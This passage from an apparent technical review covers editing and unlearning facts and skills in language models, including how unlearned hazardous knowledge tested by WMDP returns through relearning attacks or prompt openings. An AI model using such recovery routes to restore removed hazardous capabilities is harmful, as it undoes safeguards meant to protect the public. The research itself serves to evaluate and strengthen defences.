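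Holmov and colleagues found evidence that ROME overrides facts rather than erasing them. Using 3,000 edits, they trained a mask to restore the original answers by setting some of the edited layer's weights to zero. They then applied the mask to 1,700 other edits. In GPT-2 XL, it removed 10% of the layer's weights and made the model prefer the original answer in 82% of these cases. Two newer models did so in 79% and 68% of cases. The mask had not been trained on those facts, so the original answers must have survived somewhere in the model.

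They also found a likely mechanism. In GPT-2 XL, the edited layer's contribution to the new answer was 35 times its normal size. Attention in later layers then gave this signal far too much weight, while later MLPs behaved much as they had before the edit. When the researchers applied the mask during editing, ROME's success rate fell from 98% to 38%.

Hase and colleagues had suggested that information builds up over many layers and that a strong enough change in one layer can override the rest. The mask result supports this. The original fact might still depend on a small set of weights, but ROME's success is not evidence that it does, or that the edited layer contains those weights.

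### Editing a regularity

Researchers can test the other half of the prediction using facts that belong to a regular structure. Nishi, Ramesh and colleagues (2024), in *Representation Shattering in Transformers*, trained a small transformer on 2,048 invented items arranged in three rings. The training data gave the item one, two, three or four places before or after another. The items' activations in the trained model also formed rings, and the model could answer questions about combinations of steps absent from the training data.

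The researchers then used ROME to change one item's neighbour. This distorted the ring, sometimes destroying it, and made the model worse at recalling and inferring facts about other items. The damage was greater the further the edit moved the answer around the ring. They call this representation shattering, and found similar effects for days of the week in pretrained Llama and Mamba models.

Editing one fact in a regular structure, such as the order of the days of the week, can cause trouble because other facts depend on it. If the day after Monday becomes Thursday, then either Tuesday has no day before it or several other answers must change. A birth date is not part of such a pattern. Nishi and colleagues' result is good evidence that edits to a regular structure can disturb many cases, although their invented data included no arbitrary facts for comparison.

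An edit can also target a rule. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Distributed Multi-Layer Editing for Rule-Level Knowledge in Large Language Models*, tried to change 200 rules from mathematics and physics. Each rule appeared as a formula, a description in words and a worked example. One edit changed the formula for the geometric mean from √(*ab*) to √(*a* + *b*), which makes the geometric mean of 16 and 9 equal 5 instead of 12.

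Causal tracing in GPT-J linked formulas and descriptions to layers 2 to 4 and examples to layers 13 to 15. Wang and colleagues therefore designed a method that edits formulas and descriptions in early layers and examples in middle layers. The table gives results for Qwen2-7B. MEMIT extends ROME by spreading its changes over several layers.

| Method | Edited prompt | New numerical examples | Consistency across the three forms |
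|---|---|---|---|
| ROME | 95.3% | 38.9% | 19.6% |
| MEMIT | 97.8% | 39.9% | 19.6% |
| Separate edits for all three forms, same layers | 97.2% | 50.6% | 82.5% |
| Wang and colleagues' method | 98.2% | 64.6% | 87.6% |

ROME and MEMIT edited one form of a rule at a time. They could change the model's output for that form, but its output for the other forms seldom changed. Editing all three forms raised consistency from about 20% to 82.5% without any special choice of layers. Matching the layers to the forms added only five percentage points, though it helped more with numerical examples. Wang and colleagues take the single-form results as evidence that different layers hold different forms, but their own comparison suggests that most of the gain in consistency came from editing all three forms.

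A model's ability to state a rule may thus be separate from its ability to apply it, much as a person can recite a grammar rule without using it in speech. Slocum and colleagues saw a related separation after fine-tuning a model on documents claiming that gravity follows an inverse-cube law. The model used the false law in physics problems, but could identify it as false when asked to criticize a text that stated it.

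The rule edits also had large side effects. Across four models, only 17% to 50% of answers that should have stayed the same did so after ROME edits. These figures aren't directly comparable to the 78.9% for similar subjects in CounterFact, because CounterFact compares the probabilities of two answers, whereas Wang and colleagues had another model grade free-form answers. They also did not edit ordinary facts under the same conditions for comparison.

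### How much of the prediction survives

ROME can change a fact about one subject while leaving most similar subjects alone, which agrees with the first half of the prediction. But its side effects depend on how much subjects' keys overlap, not directly on how arbitrary the fact is. An edit to a person's birth date uses the same key as that person's profession, so it could damage the model's recall of the profession even if the date is arbitrary. CounterFact is also a poor test of arbitrariness, because many of its facts, such as a scientist's field, are partly predictable from other knowledge.

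The rings and the days of the week support the second half. The edits to mathematical and physical rules provide less evidence about it, because most of them did not change the rule consistently, and an edit that leaves a regularity in place cannot show what happens when the regularity changes.

A fairer test would edit birth dates and the order of the weekdays in the same model, with the edits matched for the size of the weight change and the model's initial confidence. Researchers would then count how many other dates, facts about the same people and answers about weekdays went wrong. To test a true rule, they could train the model to form every regular past tense differently, then test it on invented verbs to see whether the rule had changed or only the model's answers for the verbs used in training.

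## Removing facts and removing capabilities after training

Editing a fact gives the model a new answer, though the old one may remain in the weights. Unlearning supplies no new answer, and its target is often much larger than one fact. The target may be everything the model learned from certain documents, a set of facts, or an ability such as understanding German or writing Python.

### Documents, facts and abilities

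People who ask a company to delete their data from a model, for example under European privacy law, want the model to be as it would have been without that data. Retraining from scratch on the remaining data would achieve this, but it is usually too expensive for a large model, so researchers try to approximate the result by adjusting the existing model.

A model that meets this standard may still know what was in the documents. Yoon, Jun and No (2026) point out in *Position* that a retrained model can give the same answer if the information also appears elsewhere in its training data. That is fine for deleting documents, but it is a failure if the aim is to remove a fact or an ability, because the developer then wants the knowledge gone wherever it came from.

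*We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining* (Triantafillou, Humayun and colleagues, 2026) calls the deletion of particular examples "untraining" and reserves "unlearning" for removing the whole concept or behaviour they represent, so that the model resembles one that never saw any example of it. Yoon and colleagues use the terms nearly the opposite way, wanting to keep "machine unlearning" for the deletion of particular data. Both groups agree that researchers often claim one goal but test for the other.

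The difference matters most for abilities. Yoon and colleagues imagine a company that trains a model on mathematical solutions it had no right to use, which makes the model better at mathematics in general. If the company then trains the model to refuse those problems, the model will seem to have unlearned the solutions when tested on the same problems, but it will keep the general improvement. To find out whether the improvement should also disappear, the company would need to know whether a model trained without the solutions would have it. Some abilities don't allow this comparison. Triantafillou and colleagues cite detecting edges in images, which a network can learn from so many different examples that there is no natural set to leave out.

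### Why a rule outlives some of its examples

Triantafillou and colleagues illustrate the problem with a training set of many circles and few stars. The forget set contains two circles and one star. A model retrained without these three still classifies the two circles correctly, because it can learn about circles from the others, but it gets the star wrong. The star has high self-influence, Feldman's measure of memorization, which means the model gets it right only if trained on it. They also use cross-influence, which measures how much training on one example helps with another. Deleting an example with high self-influence and low cross-influence affects the model only on that example, and deleting one that is low on both measures changes nothing.

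The frequency-consistency equation for the reading networks gives the same result. Suppose the word in the earlier example, which has ten similarly spelled neighbours, has a frequency of 20. If all ten neighbours are friends, deleting the word from the training data lowers its output only from 0.99 to 0.64. If nine of the ten are enemies, its output falls from 0.89 to −0.54, which is wrong. The regular word's output would still be correct, at 0.07, even if nine of its ten friends were deleted too.

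So even perfect deletion of some examples leaves a rule in place if enough other examples support it. To remove the rule, an unlearning method has to generalize from the examples it is given to the rest that support the rule. Triantafillou and colleagues cite experiments on corrupted training data in which methods designed to delete particular examples failed badly when the forget set contained only some of the corrupted examples. They credit Schoepf and colleagues (2025) with the first study of how the regularity of the corruption affects this, and list the wider question as open.

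### Three training objectives

Most unlearning methods fine-tune the model with one objective for the forget set and another for the retain set. In the formulas below, π(*y*|*x*) is the probability that the model gives answer *y* to prompt *x*, and π₀(*y*|*x*) is that probability before unlearning.

Gradient ascent reverses ordinary training by minimizing the average, over the forget set, of

log π(*y*|*x*)

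Gradient ascent lowers the log-probability of an answer, which has no lower limit, and the push on the weights does not fade once the answer has become very unlikely. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024) found in *Negative Preference Optimization* that gradient ascent alone quickly ruins a model's general performance, until the model writes gibberish.

Their alternative, negative preference optimization (NPO), minimizes the average of

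(2/β) × log( 1 + (π(*y*|*x*) / π₀(*y*|*x*))^β )

If *r* is the ratio of the two probabilities, NPO's gradient equals that of gradient ascent multiplied by 2*r*^β / (1 + *r*^β). This factor starts at 1 and shrinks as the answer becomes less likely. When the probability is a hundredth of its original value, the factor is 0.02 if β is 1, and 0.77 if β is 0.1. As β approaches zero, NPO turns into gradient ascent. NPO is more stable, but it still suppresses particular answers. Triantafillou and colleagues cite a study in which models trained with either method stopped producing the target text but expressed the same information in other words.

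The third method changes activations instead of answers. Li, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *The WMDP Benchmark*, developed it to remove hazardous knowledge, and it is now known as representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU). It minimizes

Σ ‖M(*t*) − *c***u**‖² + α × Σ ‖M(*t*) − M₀(*t*)‖²

M(*t*) is the model's internal activation for token *t*, and M₀(*t*) is the activation before unlearning. The first sum runs over tokens in the forget set and pushes activations on this hazardous text towards a random direction, **u**, scaled by *c*. The second runs over tokens in the retain set and keeps their activations where they were. The method's weakness is that it disrupts the model's processing of the hazardous text without making the model equivalent to one that never learned the material.

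### What WMDP measures

WMDP, the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, is the usual test for removing hazardous knowledge. Its multiple-choice questions have four options each, so guessing scores 25%. The first version had 4,157 questions, while *ICCU* (2026) lists 1,273 on biology, 1,987 on cybersecurity and 408 on chemistry. To avoid publishing dangerous information, Li and colleagues asked about knowledge closely related to it or needed before it. A method succeeds if the model does worse on WMDP but about as well as before on a general test such as MMLU, which covers 57 subjects.

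WMDP groups its questions by field, not by whether they test facts or know-how. Many of the biology topics concern history, published research and laboratory methods. Carrying out a laboratory method takes skill, but a model can answer a question about one step by recalling a fact. Some cybersecurity questions come closer to testing an ability, because they require reasoning about code or interpreting network data. Cybersecurity makes up 54% of ICCU's list, but that section also covers basic concepts and the uses of well-known tools.

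WMDP therefore probably tests facts more than know-how, although the exact balance is unclear. None of its multiple-choice questions requires a model to carry out a long project. Li and colleagues warn that a model with a high score may still be unable to combine what it knows into the steps needed to make a weapon. They consider a low score more informative, since a model without the knowledge can't help much. After unlearning, however, a low score may mean only that the model no longer answers such questions, which is why Yoon and colleagues classify WMDP as a test of suppression.

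### Frequent facts are harder to remove

In *Not All Data Are Unlearned Equally*, Krishnan, Reddy and Mosbach (2025) trained small GPT-2 models on 10,000 invented biographies. Some biographies appeared ten times as often as others. The researchers then used gradient ascent on questions and answers to make the models forget where certain people worked.

In the smallest model, accuracy on these questions fell below 20% for both frequent and rare people. But when the model had to complete a sentence from a biography, it kept about 20 percentage points more of its accuracy for frequent people than for rare ones. Training it to answer "I don't know" removed even less knowledge, since it could still complete at least 98% of the biographies in both groups. Larger models also failed the questions but could still complete more of the biographies.

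The researchers drew the biographical details at random, so frequency was the only systematic difference between the groups. They found the same pattern in OLMo-7B with real facts such as capital cities and book authors. The frequent facts appeared at least 100 times as often as the rare ones in the model's training data. Even when the model stopped giving a frequent fact as an answer, it could still judge whether the answer was true almost as well as before. With real facts, frequency may not be the only cause, because a famous capital is also connected to more of the other facts stored in the model.

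Krishnan and colleagues compared facts only with other facts. But a grammatical rule appears in far more training examples than almost any fact, so it could be harder to remove even if the network stored rules and facts in the same way.

### Links to other knowledge

Shah, Hu and Le (2025), in *What the "Spotless" Mind Remembers*, tested whether connections between facts protect them from removal. They mapped which people, places and things appear together in the Harry Potter books and in Wikipedia articles about US senators, and gave each prompt an entanglement score. Each name in the prompt adds 0.85^*h*, where *h* is the number of links between that name and the nearest central figure on the map. A prompt that names one central figure and one person two links away scores 1 + 0.72 = 1.72.

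They applied two unlearning methods to four models with 2.7 to 13 billion weights. The first, Who's Harry Potter, trains the model to replace specific answers with generic ones. The second combines gradient ascent with a penalty for changing the model's answers on the retain set. The table shows the average correlations between a prompt's entanglement score and how often the model recalled the fact.

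| Model | Correlation with recall |
|---|---|
| Before unlearning | +0.39 to +0.51 |
| After Who's Harry Potter | +0.16 to +0.33 |
| After gradient ascent with a penalty | −0.14 to −0.25 |

The most entangled prompts were still the most likely to bring out the fact after the first method, but the least likely after gradient ascent. Shah and colleagues suggest that well-connected facts share weights with many other facts in the forget set, so gradient ascent damages those weights repeatedly. Generic answers may instead leave the model's way of retrieving the fact intact.

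To test whether entanglement was the cause, they reworded prompts without changing the question, for instance by replacing a pronoun with a name. When rewording raised the score, recall rose from 0.11 to 0.69 after unlearning with Who's Harry Potter, but fell from 0.13 to 0.04 after unlearning with gradient ascent. These results are not conclusive, because the score changes while the fact stays the same. The score therefore describes the prompt rather than how the model stores the fact, and an added name may raise recall by giving a clue to the answer. A clue would not explain why recall fell after gradient ascent, but added names from the forget set could trigger the disruption that gradient ascent was meant to cause.

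Another of the study's results conflicts with this. Prompts that appealed to authority, such as "As a Hogwarts records official", had the highest entanglement scores on average, yet after gradient ascent every model recalled more facts with them than with plain questions, by 5 to 17 percentage points. The negative correlations are also weak, since a correlation of −0.25 accounts for only about 6% of the variation. The study is good evidence that the effect of entanglement depends on the unlearning method, but weaker evidence about why.

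### Facts that follow from other facts

A model can deduce some forgotten facts from others it still knows. *Evaluating Deep Unlearning in Large Language Models* (Wu, Yadav and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which a model forgets that Camila Flores's child is Wyatt Ross. If it still knows that Xavier Ross is Wyatt's father and Camila's husband, it can work out the forgotten fact. The paper defines deep unlearning as removing enough facts that the target no longer follows from the rest. Here, removing the target and either of the other two facts is enough.

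The researchers taught four models 400 family relationships and 300 biographical facts about 100 fictional people, and wrote down 48 rules that connect the relationships. They then tried to remove 55 of the relationships, one at a time, with four unlearning methods. Some targets required removing more than ten facts. For each attempt, they measured how many of the necessary facts the method removed and how many of the others it kept. No method averaged 80% on both. Gradient ascent on Llama2-7b did best, removing 75% of the necessary facts while keeping at least 80% of the rest.

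Wu and colleagues gave the methods only the target fact, so the methods could remove supporting facts only as a side effect. Gradient ascent could make a model forget the target alone with little other damage. When they applied it more strongly, it mainly damaged other family relationships. The two Llama models kept more than 80% of the biographical facts but only about 60% of the relationships. The extra forgetting therefore spread to similar facts, but not precisely to the ones that implied the target.

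*Making LLMs Truly Forget* (2026) addresses this by searching for the chains of facts that lead to the target. It treats them as a network and finds a minimum cut, the set of links with the lowest total weight whose removal breaks every chain. An existing unlearning method then removes the selected facts. The paper reports much deeper forgetting than methods that remove only the target. When a model reasons in writing before it answers, the fact may reappear in the reasoning, so *REDaCT* (2026) requires unlearning to remove it from both the reasoning and the answer.

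How much a model seems to have forgotten also depends on how a question uses the fact. Qian, Zhang and colleagues (2026) wrote questions that require a fact without stating it in *Leak-Resistant Unlearning*. For example, answering on which continent a person held citizenship requires the fact that the country was France. The table shows the drop in Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy as a percentage of its original value. The task vector method fine-tunes a copy of the model on the material to be forgotten, then subtracts the resulting change in weights from the original weights.

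| Method | Direct question | Chain of facts | Ruling out alternatives | Reasoning back from a false consequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 72.0% | 82.8% | 33.3% | 88.6% |
| Task vector | 59.0% | 63.5% | 34.9% | 27.6% |
| RMU | 22.0% | 33.0% | 81.3% | 10.6% |

A test that used only direct questions would make gradient ascent look far more thorough than it is. But a large drop in score on indirect questions doesn't always mean the fact is gone, because the method may have damaged the reasoning those questions require. This could explain why RMU had little effect on direct questions but a large effect on questions that involve ruling out alternatives.

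Deduction also makes facts and rules harder to separate, because a model can use a rule to recover a deleted fact. It could not work out a deleted birth date, but it can work out who Camila's child is using a rule about families. A developer could prevent this by removing the rule, but the model would then fail on every other family too.

### Removing a skill

In *Effective Skill Unlearning through Intervention and Abstention*, Li, Sun and Weng (2025) tried to remove school mathematics, Python programming and the understanding of individual languages. Their more successful method, Key Space Detection, records the activations in an MLP's hidden layer while the model reads questions that use the skill. It then defines a box centred on the average activation, extending a fixed number of standard deviations along each neuron. In the last layer of Llama-3-8B, a box of the right size contained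 all the mathematics questions and none of the programming ones. If a new question's activations fall inside the box, the system stops the model and prints "Your query is not valid."

In most tests, this reduced performance on the chosen skill by more than 80% and on other skills by less than 10%. However, the method blocks the skill without removing it, since the weights do not change. The researchers also tested mathematics on new questions from the same collection they had used to draw the box, so problems in a very different style might fall outside it.

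Their other method, Neuron Adjust, shifts the activations of individual neurons away from the values typical of the skill. It also leaves the weights unchanged, but it gives a better idea of how much of the network different skills share. It suppressed English, Spanish and Hindi fairly cleanly, but suppressing German, Chinese, Vietnamese or Arabic seriously damaged at least one other language. An older method that deletes neurons could remove mathematics and leave programming intact. But when the researchers used it to remove programming and keep mathematics, the model produced nonsense after losing just 0.01% of its neurons. These results fit the expectation that abilities share more of a network than isolated facts do, but Li, Sun and Weng did not remove any isolated facts for comparison.

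Atil, Gupta and Passonneau (2026), in *Model Unlearning Objectives Vary for Distinct Language Functions*, compared unlearning hazardous knowledge with unlearning toxicity, a model's tendency to produce abusive language. They adapted RMU for hazardous knowledge, but the same objective reduced toxicity by only 2–3%. Using probes, they found that the direction associated with toxicity changed from layer to layer. They therefore trained the model to reduce its activation along a separate direction in each of nine layers, which lowered toxicity by 6–24%.

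Atil and colleagues conclude that different kinds of unlearning need different objectives. Their results on toxicity support this, but hazardous knowledge was not easy to remove either. Ordinary RMU clearly improved their combined score for forgetting and general ability in only one of four models, Mistral-7B, where the score rose from 0.28 to 0.40. Their own version raised the score in three models but reduced Llama-3.1-8B's to zero. Toxicity is also a poor stand-in for a rule, because it is a tendency to choose certain words and has no correct answers to generalize.

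### Comparing facts with rules

None of the studies discussed here compares removing facts with removing rules while matching them for frequency and difficulty. Krishnan and colleagues varied frequency, but only among facts. Atil and colleagues compared two very different targets without matching how often the models had seen them or how well they had learned them. They also measured one with multiple-choice questions and the other by scoring generated text. *Digital Metabolism* (2026) gives a mathematical limit on how much removing facts can harm logical reasoning, but it assumes that facts and logical reasoning rely on largely different parts of the network, which such a comparison would have to establish.

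Researchers could run a matched comparison using invented biographies. Each person's employer could be random in one group and determined by their city of birth in another. Researchers would train a model until it named employers equally accurately for both groups, remove the employers of half the people in each group from the model, and then test it on everyone's employer.

Frequency would still be hard to match. If every biography appears 100 times and 500 people follow the rule, the training data contains each person's employer 100 times but 50,000 examples of the rule. Researchers could match how often each person appears or how often each pattern appears, but not both at once. They would need to run the experiment both ways to learn whether a rule is hard to remove because of how the network stores it or only because it appeared so often in training.

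## Relearning what was removed

Retraining a model after unlearning can reveal knowledge that survived in its weights. The idea goes back to experiments in the 1980s and 1990s, in which researchers damaged a trained network, retrained it on some of the items it had known, and found that it also recovered items left out of the retraining.

### Recovery in damaged networks

In *Relearning after Damage in Connectionist Networks*, Plaut (1992) used a network that turns the spellings of 40 short words into meanings, each a pattern over 68 features. An intermediate layer turns the letters into a rough meaning, which a group of clean-up units then refines. Plaut removed either 30% of the connections from the letters or half of the connections from the clean-up units. Either kind of damage cut accuracy to about 20%. He then retrained the network on half of the words.

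After damage to the clean-up connections, the retrained words passed 90% within 20 training passes. The other words rose from 20% to 68%, although retraining did not include them. After damage near the letters, the retrained words took more than 40 passes to reach 90%, and the others did not improve. The first result replicated earlier findings by Hinton and Sejnowski (1986) and Hinton and Plaut (1987), who had added noise to networks' weights.

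A very small linear network shows why it matters where the damage is. Suppose the network computes each answer by multiplying an item's own weight by a weight that all items share. Item A's own weight is 3, item B's is −1, and the shared weight is 1, so the answers are 3 and −1. Both are correct, and neither can be worked out from the other.

Now suppose damage sets the shared weight to 0, so both answers become 0, and we retrain on A alone. The gradient for each weight is the error multiplied by the other weight, so at first only the shared weight moves, because A's own weight is being multiplied by 0. By the time A's answer is back at 3, the shared weight is 0.95 and A's own weight is 3.15. B's own weight is still −1, so B's answer has returned to −0.95. If the damage had instead set both items' own weights to 0, retraining on A would have restored A's answer but left B's at 0.

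Plaut's more general explanation is that retraining on some words helps others to the extent that they all need the same changes to the weights. Words with similar meanings need similar clean-up, so repairing clean-up for some also repairs it for others. The connections from the letters have no such pattern, because words that look alike, such as *cat* and *cot*, usually have unrelated meanings.

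Some patients recover in the same way. EE, a postal worker with brain damage from a fall, relearned 12 of 24 words such as *cough* and *bough* with the help of pictures. His correct readings rose from 4 to 12 among the words he practised and from 1 to 7 among the rest. Other patients improved only on the words they practised, and Plaut suggests that the location of the damage explains the difference. *Relearning after Damage in Connectionist Networks* (Plaut, 1996) extends this work towards a theory of rehabilitation.

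The effect of retraining also depends on which items are used. In a second network with 100 artificial words, retraining on words with unusual meanings for their category improved performance on the other words more than retraining on typical ones did. Retraining on typical words even made the network worse at the unusual ones.

These experiments don't show whether the unpractised words came back because the network still held something specific to them, or because retraining taught it how to clean up meanings in general. Atkins and Murre (1998), in *Recovery of unrehearsed items in connectionist models*, call the first effect recovery and the second generalization. Only recovery depends on the original learning. They found that networks with hidden units can show recovery without any generalization. Across the learning conditions they tested, recovery tended to be greater when the weights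 moved further back towards their values before the forgetting.

The two-item network behaves this way. If it had never learned B, B's own weight would be close to 0, and training on A would leave B's answer close to 0.

### What a returned item proves

If a model is retrained on some people's birth dates after unlearning and then recalls other people's dates that were left out of the retraining, those dates must have survived unlearning, because one person's birth date can't be inferred from another's.

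The same test proves much less about a rule. If a developer makes a model unlearn the regular past tense and a tester retrains it on 800 regular verbs, the model will probably get 200 others right. But a model that had never known the rule could have learned to add *-ed* from the same 800 verbs. To show that the rule had survived, the tester would need to train that second model too, and find that the unlearned one needed fewer examples or reached a higher score.

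*Efficient Unlearning through Maximizing Relearning Convergence Delay* (Tran and Woo, 2026) measures relearning speed by adding up how far a model's error remains above its final level as it relearns the forget set. If the excess at four successive checks is 40, 20, 10 and 5 points, the total is 75. A model that relearns almost at once scores close to 0. Tran and Woo tested the measure on image classifiers and image generators. Relearning speed is hard to interpret without knowing how fast a model would learn the material for the first time. An unlearning method might also slow down all further training without removing anything.

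One test that avoids this problem is to retrain the model on some of the removed arbitrary facts and check whether the others return, but a negative result is less conclusive. Facts that don't return may be gone, or they may still be in the model and need longer or different training to recover.

### Retraining on some facts to recover others

Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, turned this logic into a standard test for language models. They count an answer as removed only if it has zero mutual information with the weights, which means that the weights don't depend on what the answer was. For example, the World Health Organization was founded in 1948. If it had been founded in 1949 and the model had learned that date instead, the weights after unlearning should be the same, apart from chance variation in training. The definition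 covers only answers that are practically impossible to guess from other knowledge.

Deeb and Roger mainly used Llama 3 8B. Their forget sets covered the years of twentieth-century events, school and university subjects from MMLU, hazardous knowledge from WMDP, and the birthdays of invented people, which they first taught the model by fine-tuning. They divided each set into five parts of 157 questions, unlearned all five, retrained the model on four, and tested it on the fifth. For MMLU, each part came from different subjects, so that learning one part would teach the model little about another. They unlearned the facts as plain sentences but retrained and tested the model with multiple-choice questions.

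They tried three methods: gradient ascent on the forget set combined with ordinary training on the retain set, RMU, and training on wrong answers. They considered only models that had lost at most 5% of their accuracy on the retain set. Their main measure was the recovery rate:

recovery rate = (held-out accuracy of the unlearned model after retraining) / (held-out accuracy of the original model after the same retraining)

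Every method had a recovery rate of at least 88% on the three sets of facts the model had learned in its original training. Most of the information had therefore survived unlearning.

The 88% overstates how much knowledge came back, because the formula counts correct guesses as recovered knowledge. Suppose the original model scores 60% after retraining and the unlearned one scores 53%, which is a recovery rate of 88%. With four options per question, a model that knew nothing would score 25% by guessing, and its recovery rate would be 42%. If we subtract 25 points from both scores to correct for guessing, the unlearned model has still recovered most of the knowledge (28 of 35 points, or 80%).

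Only the fine-tuned birthdays did not come back in the corrected experiment. Deeb and Roger conclude that researchers who test unlearning on recently fine-tuned facts may overestimate how well it works.

### Hazardous knowledge contains facts and skills

Deeb and Roger had to filter WMDP's questions to reduce the overlap between them. Some questions tested skills, and others relied on the same information, so retraining on one could teach the answer to another. Without the filter, a rise in the held-out score could have come from new learning.

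The filter makes the test cleaner but also narrows it to the kind of knowledge that comes in separate facts. For skills, testers need a third model, one that never had the knowledge, and have to give it the same retraining. They can then calculate how much of the gap the unlearned model closes:

surviving share = (unlearned − never learned) / (original − never learned)

Suppose the original model again scores 60% and the unlearned one 53%. If the questions test independent facts, the third model should stay at 25%, and the surviving share is 80%. If they test a skill and the third model learns enough from retraining to score 45%, the surviving share falls to 53%. Averaging both kinds of question into one score could therefore overstate how much survived.

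The surviving share describes what was in the weights. Judging how easily a user could restore a hazardous ability requires the unlearned model's score itself, because an ability that the user can reteach from available examples is a risk even if none of it survived.

### Shared wording restores forgotten names

Retraining restores held-out facts even though the retraining data contains no information about them, so the retrained and held-out facts must have something else in common. The obvious candidate is their subject. BLUR, an earlier benchmark, reported that forgotten material returns more strongly after training on text about a related topic.

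In *Rethinking Benign Relearning*, Yoon, Hong and colleagues (2026) found that BLUR had trained for more steps on some texts than on others. When they gave every text the same number of steps and took the best result for each, texts on related topics lost most of their advantage. For questions about Harry Potter, even meaningless Latin filler restored the model's old answers about as well as passages about Harry did.

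They then directly compared retraining on the same topic with retraining on the same wording. Their model had learned about 200 fictional authors from TOFU, a collection of invented biographies in question-and-answer form, and then had to forget ten of them. They tested whether it could again give a forgotten author's full name when asked who was born in a certain place on a certain date. One set of retraining questions was about the ten forgotten authors but asked for other details, such as their awards. Another used the same form as the test question to ask for the full names of authors who were not among the ten.

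In one comparison, training on the questions about the same authors restored none of the names, even after 47 steps. Training on the questions in the same form restored 80% of them after 23 steps and 70% after 47. Neither set produced any of the names in a model that had never learned about the ten authors, so the names must have survived unlearning. With only ten authors, though, one name shifts the result by about ten percentage points.

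Yoon and colleagues also found that unlearning had mainly stopped the model from starting its answers. The answers in TOFU open with similar phrases, such as "The full name of the author born in ... is", followed by the name. During unlearning, the loss rose faster on the opening than on the name. When the researchers supplied the opening, the unlearned model completed it with the right name about 90% of the time.

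To prevent this, the researchers reworded the questions in the forget set so they no longer shared a form, then repeated the unlearning. The model now failed to produce the names even when given the opening. After 50 steps of unlearning, retraining on name questions did not bring the names back either.

The word "form" here covers both a question's wording and the kind of information it asks for. Questions that ask for an author's full name share both. A clearer test would retrain one model on name questions in varied wording, and another on questions with the original wording that ask for something else. An experiment with an article about an enzyme has a similar weakness. The researchers replaced key terms with irrelevant words such as "caravans" and "kayaks", and training on the resulting nonsense restored most of what the model had forgotten. But the nonsense still contained the enzyme's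 name and words such as "catalytic", so it shared more than grammar with the article.

Deeb and Roger's results are also hard to explain by wording alone. They used plain sentences for unlearning and multiple-choice questions for retraining. Facts from the model's original training returned, but the birthdays did not, despite the same change of format. TOFU's names did return, although they too were invented facts learned by fine-tuning. Facts can therefore come back even when they are both arbitrary and recently learned, and why the birthdays did not is still unknown.

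### Changes that relearning quickly reverses

Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*, looked for the shared element in the model's activations. They recorded the MLP outputs of Llama-3.1-8B on a forget set and found their principal components, which are perpendicular directions ordered from the one along which the activations vary most to the one along which they vary least. A few components accounted for most of the variance, and thousands of minor ones accounted for the rest.

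Unlearning mainly changed the activations along the dominant components. Xiao and colleagues then retrained the model and measured how much of each change the retraining reversed. If the activation along a component is 10 before unlearning, 2 after it and 9 after retraining, then retraining has restored 7 of the 8 lost, a recovery ratio of 0.875. The ratio was often above 0.9 for dominant components and much lower for minor ones. They found the same pattern with gradient ascent, NPO, RMU and other unlearning methods.

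They derive an approximate formula for it:

recovery ratio ≈ 1 − exp(−*c*σ²*T*)

Here σ² is the variance along the component, *T* is the number of retraining steps, and *c* is a positive constant. If *c* is 0.01, a component with variance 10 recovers 95% of its change in 30 steps, while one with variance 0.1 recovers 3% and would need 3,000 steps to reach 95%. The derivation assumes that the network is approximately linear and that the retraining data vary along the same directions as the forget set.

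By this formula, even minor components recover eventually, but Xiao and colleagues give a second argument for why many may not. Retraining averages the gradients of several examples at a time. These gradients add up when the examples need the same change and mostly cancel out when each needs a different one. If ρ is the share of a component's variance that related examples have in common, the signal-to-noise ratio in a batch of *B* examples is about √(*B*ρ/(1 − ρ)). For a batch of 16, that is 12 when ρ is 0.9 and 0.4 when ρ is 0.01. They argue that ρ is high for dominant components and close to zero for minor ones, but they base this on an interpretation of what the components encode and did not measure ρ.

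Their remedy, Minor Component Unlearning (MCU), subtracts the average activation and the dominant components before computing the unlearning loss, so that the loss acts mainly on the minor components. They added it to RMU and to MLP Breaking, which pushes each MLP's output to be orthogonal to its original output. They also combined it with CIR, an earlier technique by Sondej and Yang that filters common directions out of each weight update. The table shows accuracy before relearning and accuracy on held-out questions afterward. Guessing would score about 25%.

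| Method | WMDP cybersecurity | WMDP biology | Years of events |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 57.6% | 64.0% | 68.4% |
| RMU | 28.7% → 54.6% | 26.7% → 49.8% | 33.0% → 64.3% |
| RMU with MCU | 28.8% → 53.9% | 28.0% → 48.7% | 30.8% → 54.9% |
| MLP Breaking | 27.3% → 55.8% | 29.9% → 58.8% | 27.0% → 51.5% |
| MLP Breaking with MCU | 26.0% → 52.0% | 29.1% → 57.5% | 29.0% → 49.5% |
| MLP Breaking with CIR | 20.2% → 37.2% | 22.1% → 29.7% | 32.7% → 39.4% |
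| MLP Breaking with CIR and MCU | 25.9% → 31.6% | 22.8% → 26.4% | 25.9% → 30.9% |

The last row shows a large improvement over standard unlearning, and the model kept nearly all its general ability, with its MMLU score falling from 65.1% to about 64%. But most of the improvement comes from CIR. MCU alone usually lowered the score after relearning by only one to four points. The held-out sets were also small, with roughly 40 questions on cybersecurity and 30 on biology.

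When Xiao and colleagues compared models that had forgotten equally well, adding MCU to CIR lowered the post-relearning cybersecurity score from 38.9% to 32.6%. Subtracting the same number of middle-ranking or random directions instead left the score at about 37%, so choosing the dominant components matters.

### A blocked route to facts that remain

These results suggest that standard unlearning blocks a route that many facts share but leaves the information specific to each fact in place. In the two-item network, this corresponds to setting the shared weight to zero. Retraining on any of the facts reopens the route, and the network can again recall the others with their details intact.

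The most direct evidence comes from Yoon and colleagues, who brought back the names without any retraining by supplying the start of the sentence. They also found that training a small adapter restored the names faster than retraining all the weights. We would expect this if most of the repair is the same for every name, because an adapter can change the model only along a limited number of directions.

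In *Erase or Hide?*, Yang, Kim and colleagues (2025) looked for the neurons that block a forgotten answer. They estimated each neuron's influence on the answer by multiplying its activation by the gradient of the answer's probability. A positive result means that the neuron makes the answer more likely, and a negative one that it makes it less likely. Unlearning mostly left the existing positive influences in place and chiefly added negative ones, whereas erasing the fact should have weakened the positive ones. They call the neurons responsible "spurious unlearning neurons" because these neurons hide the fact.

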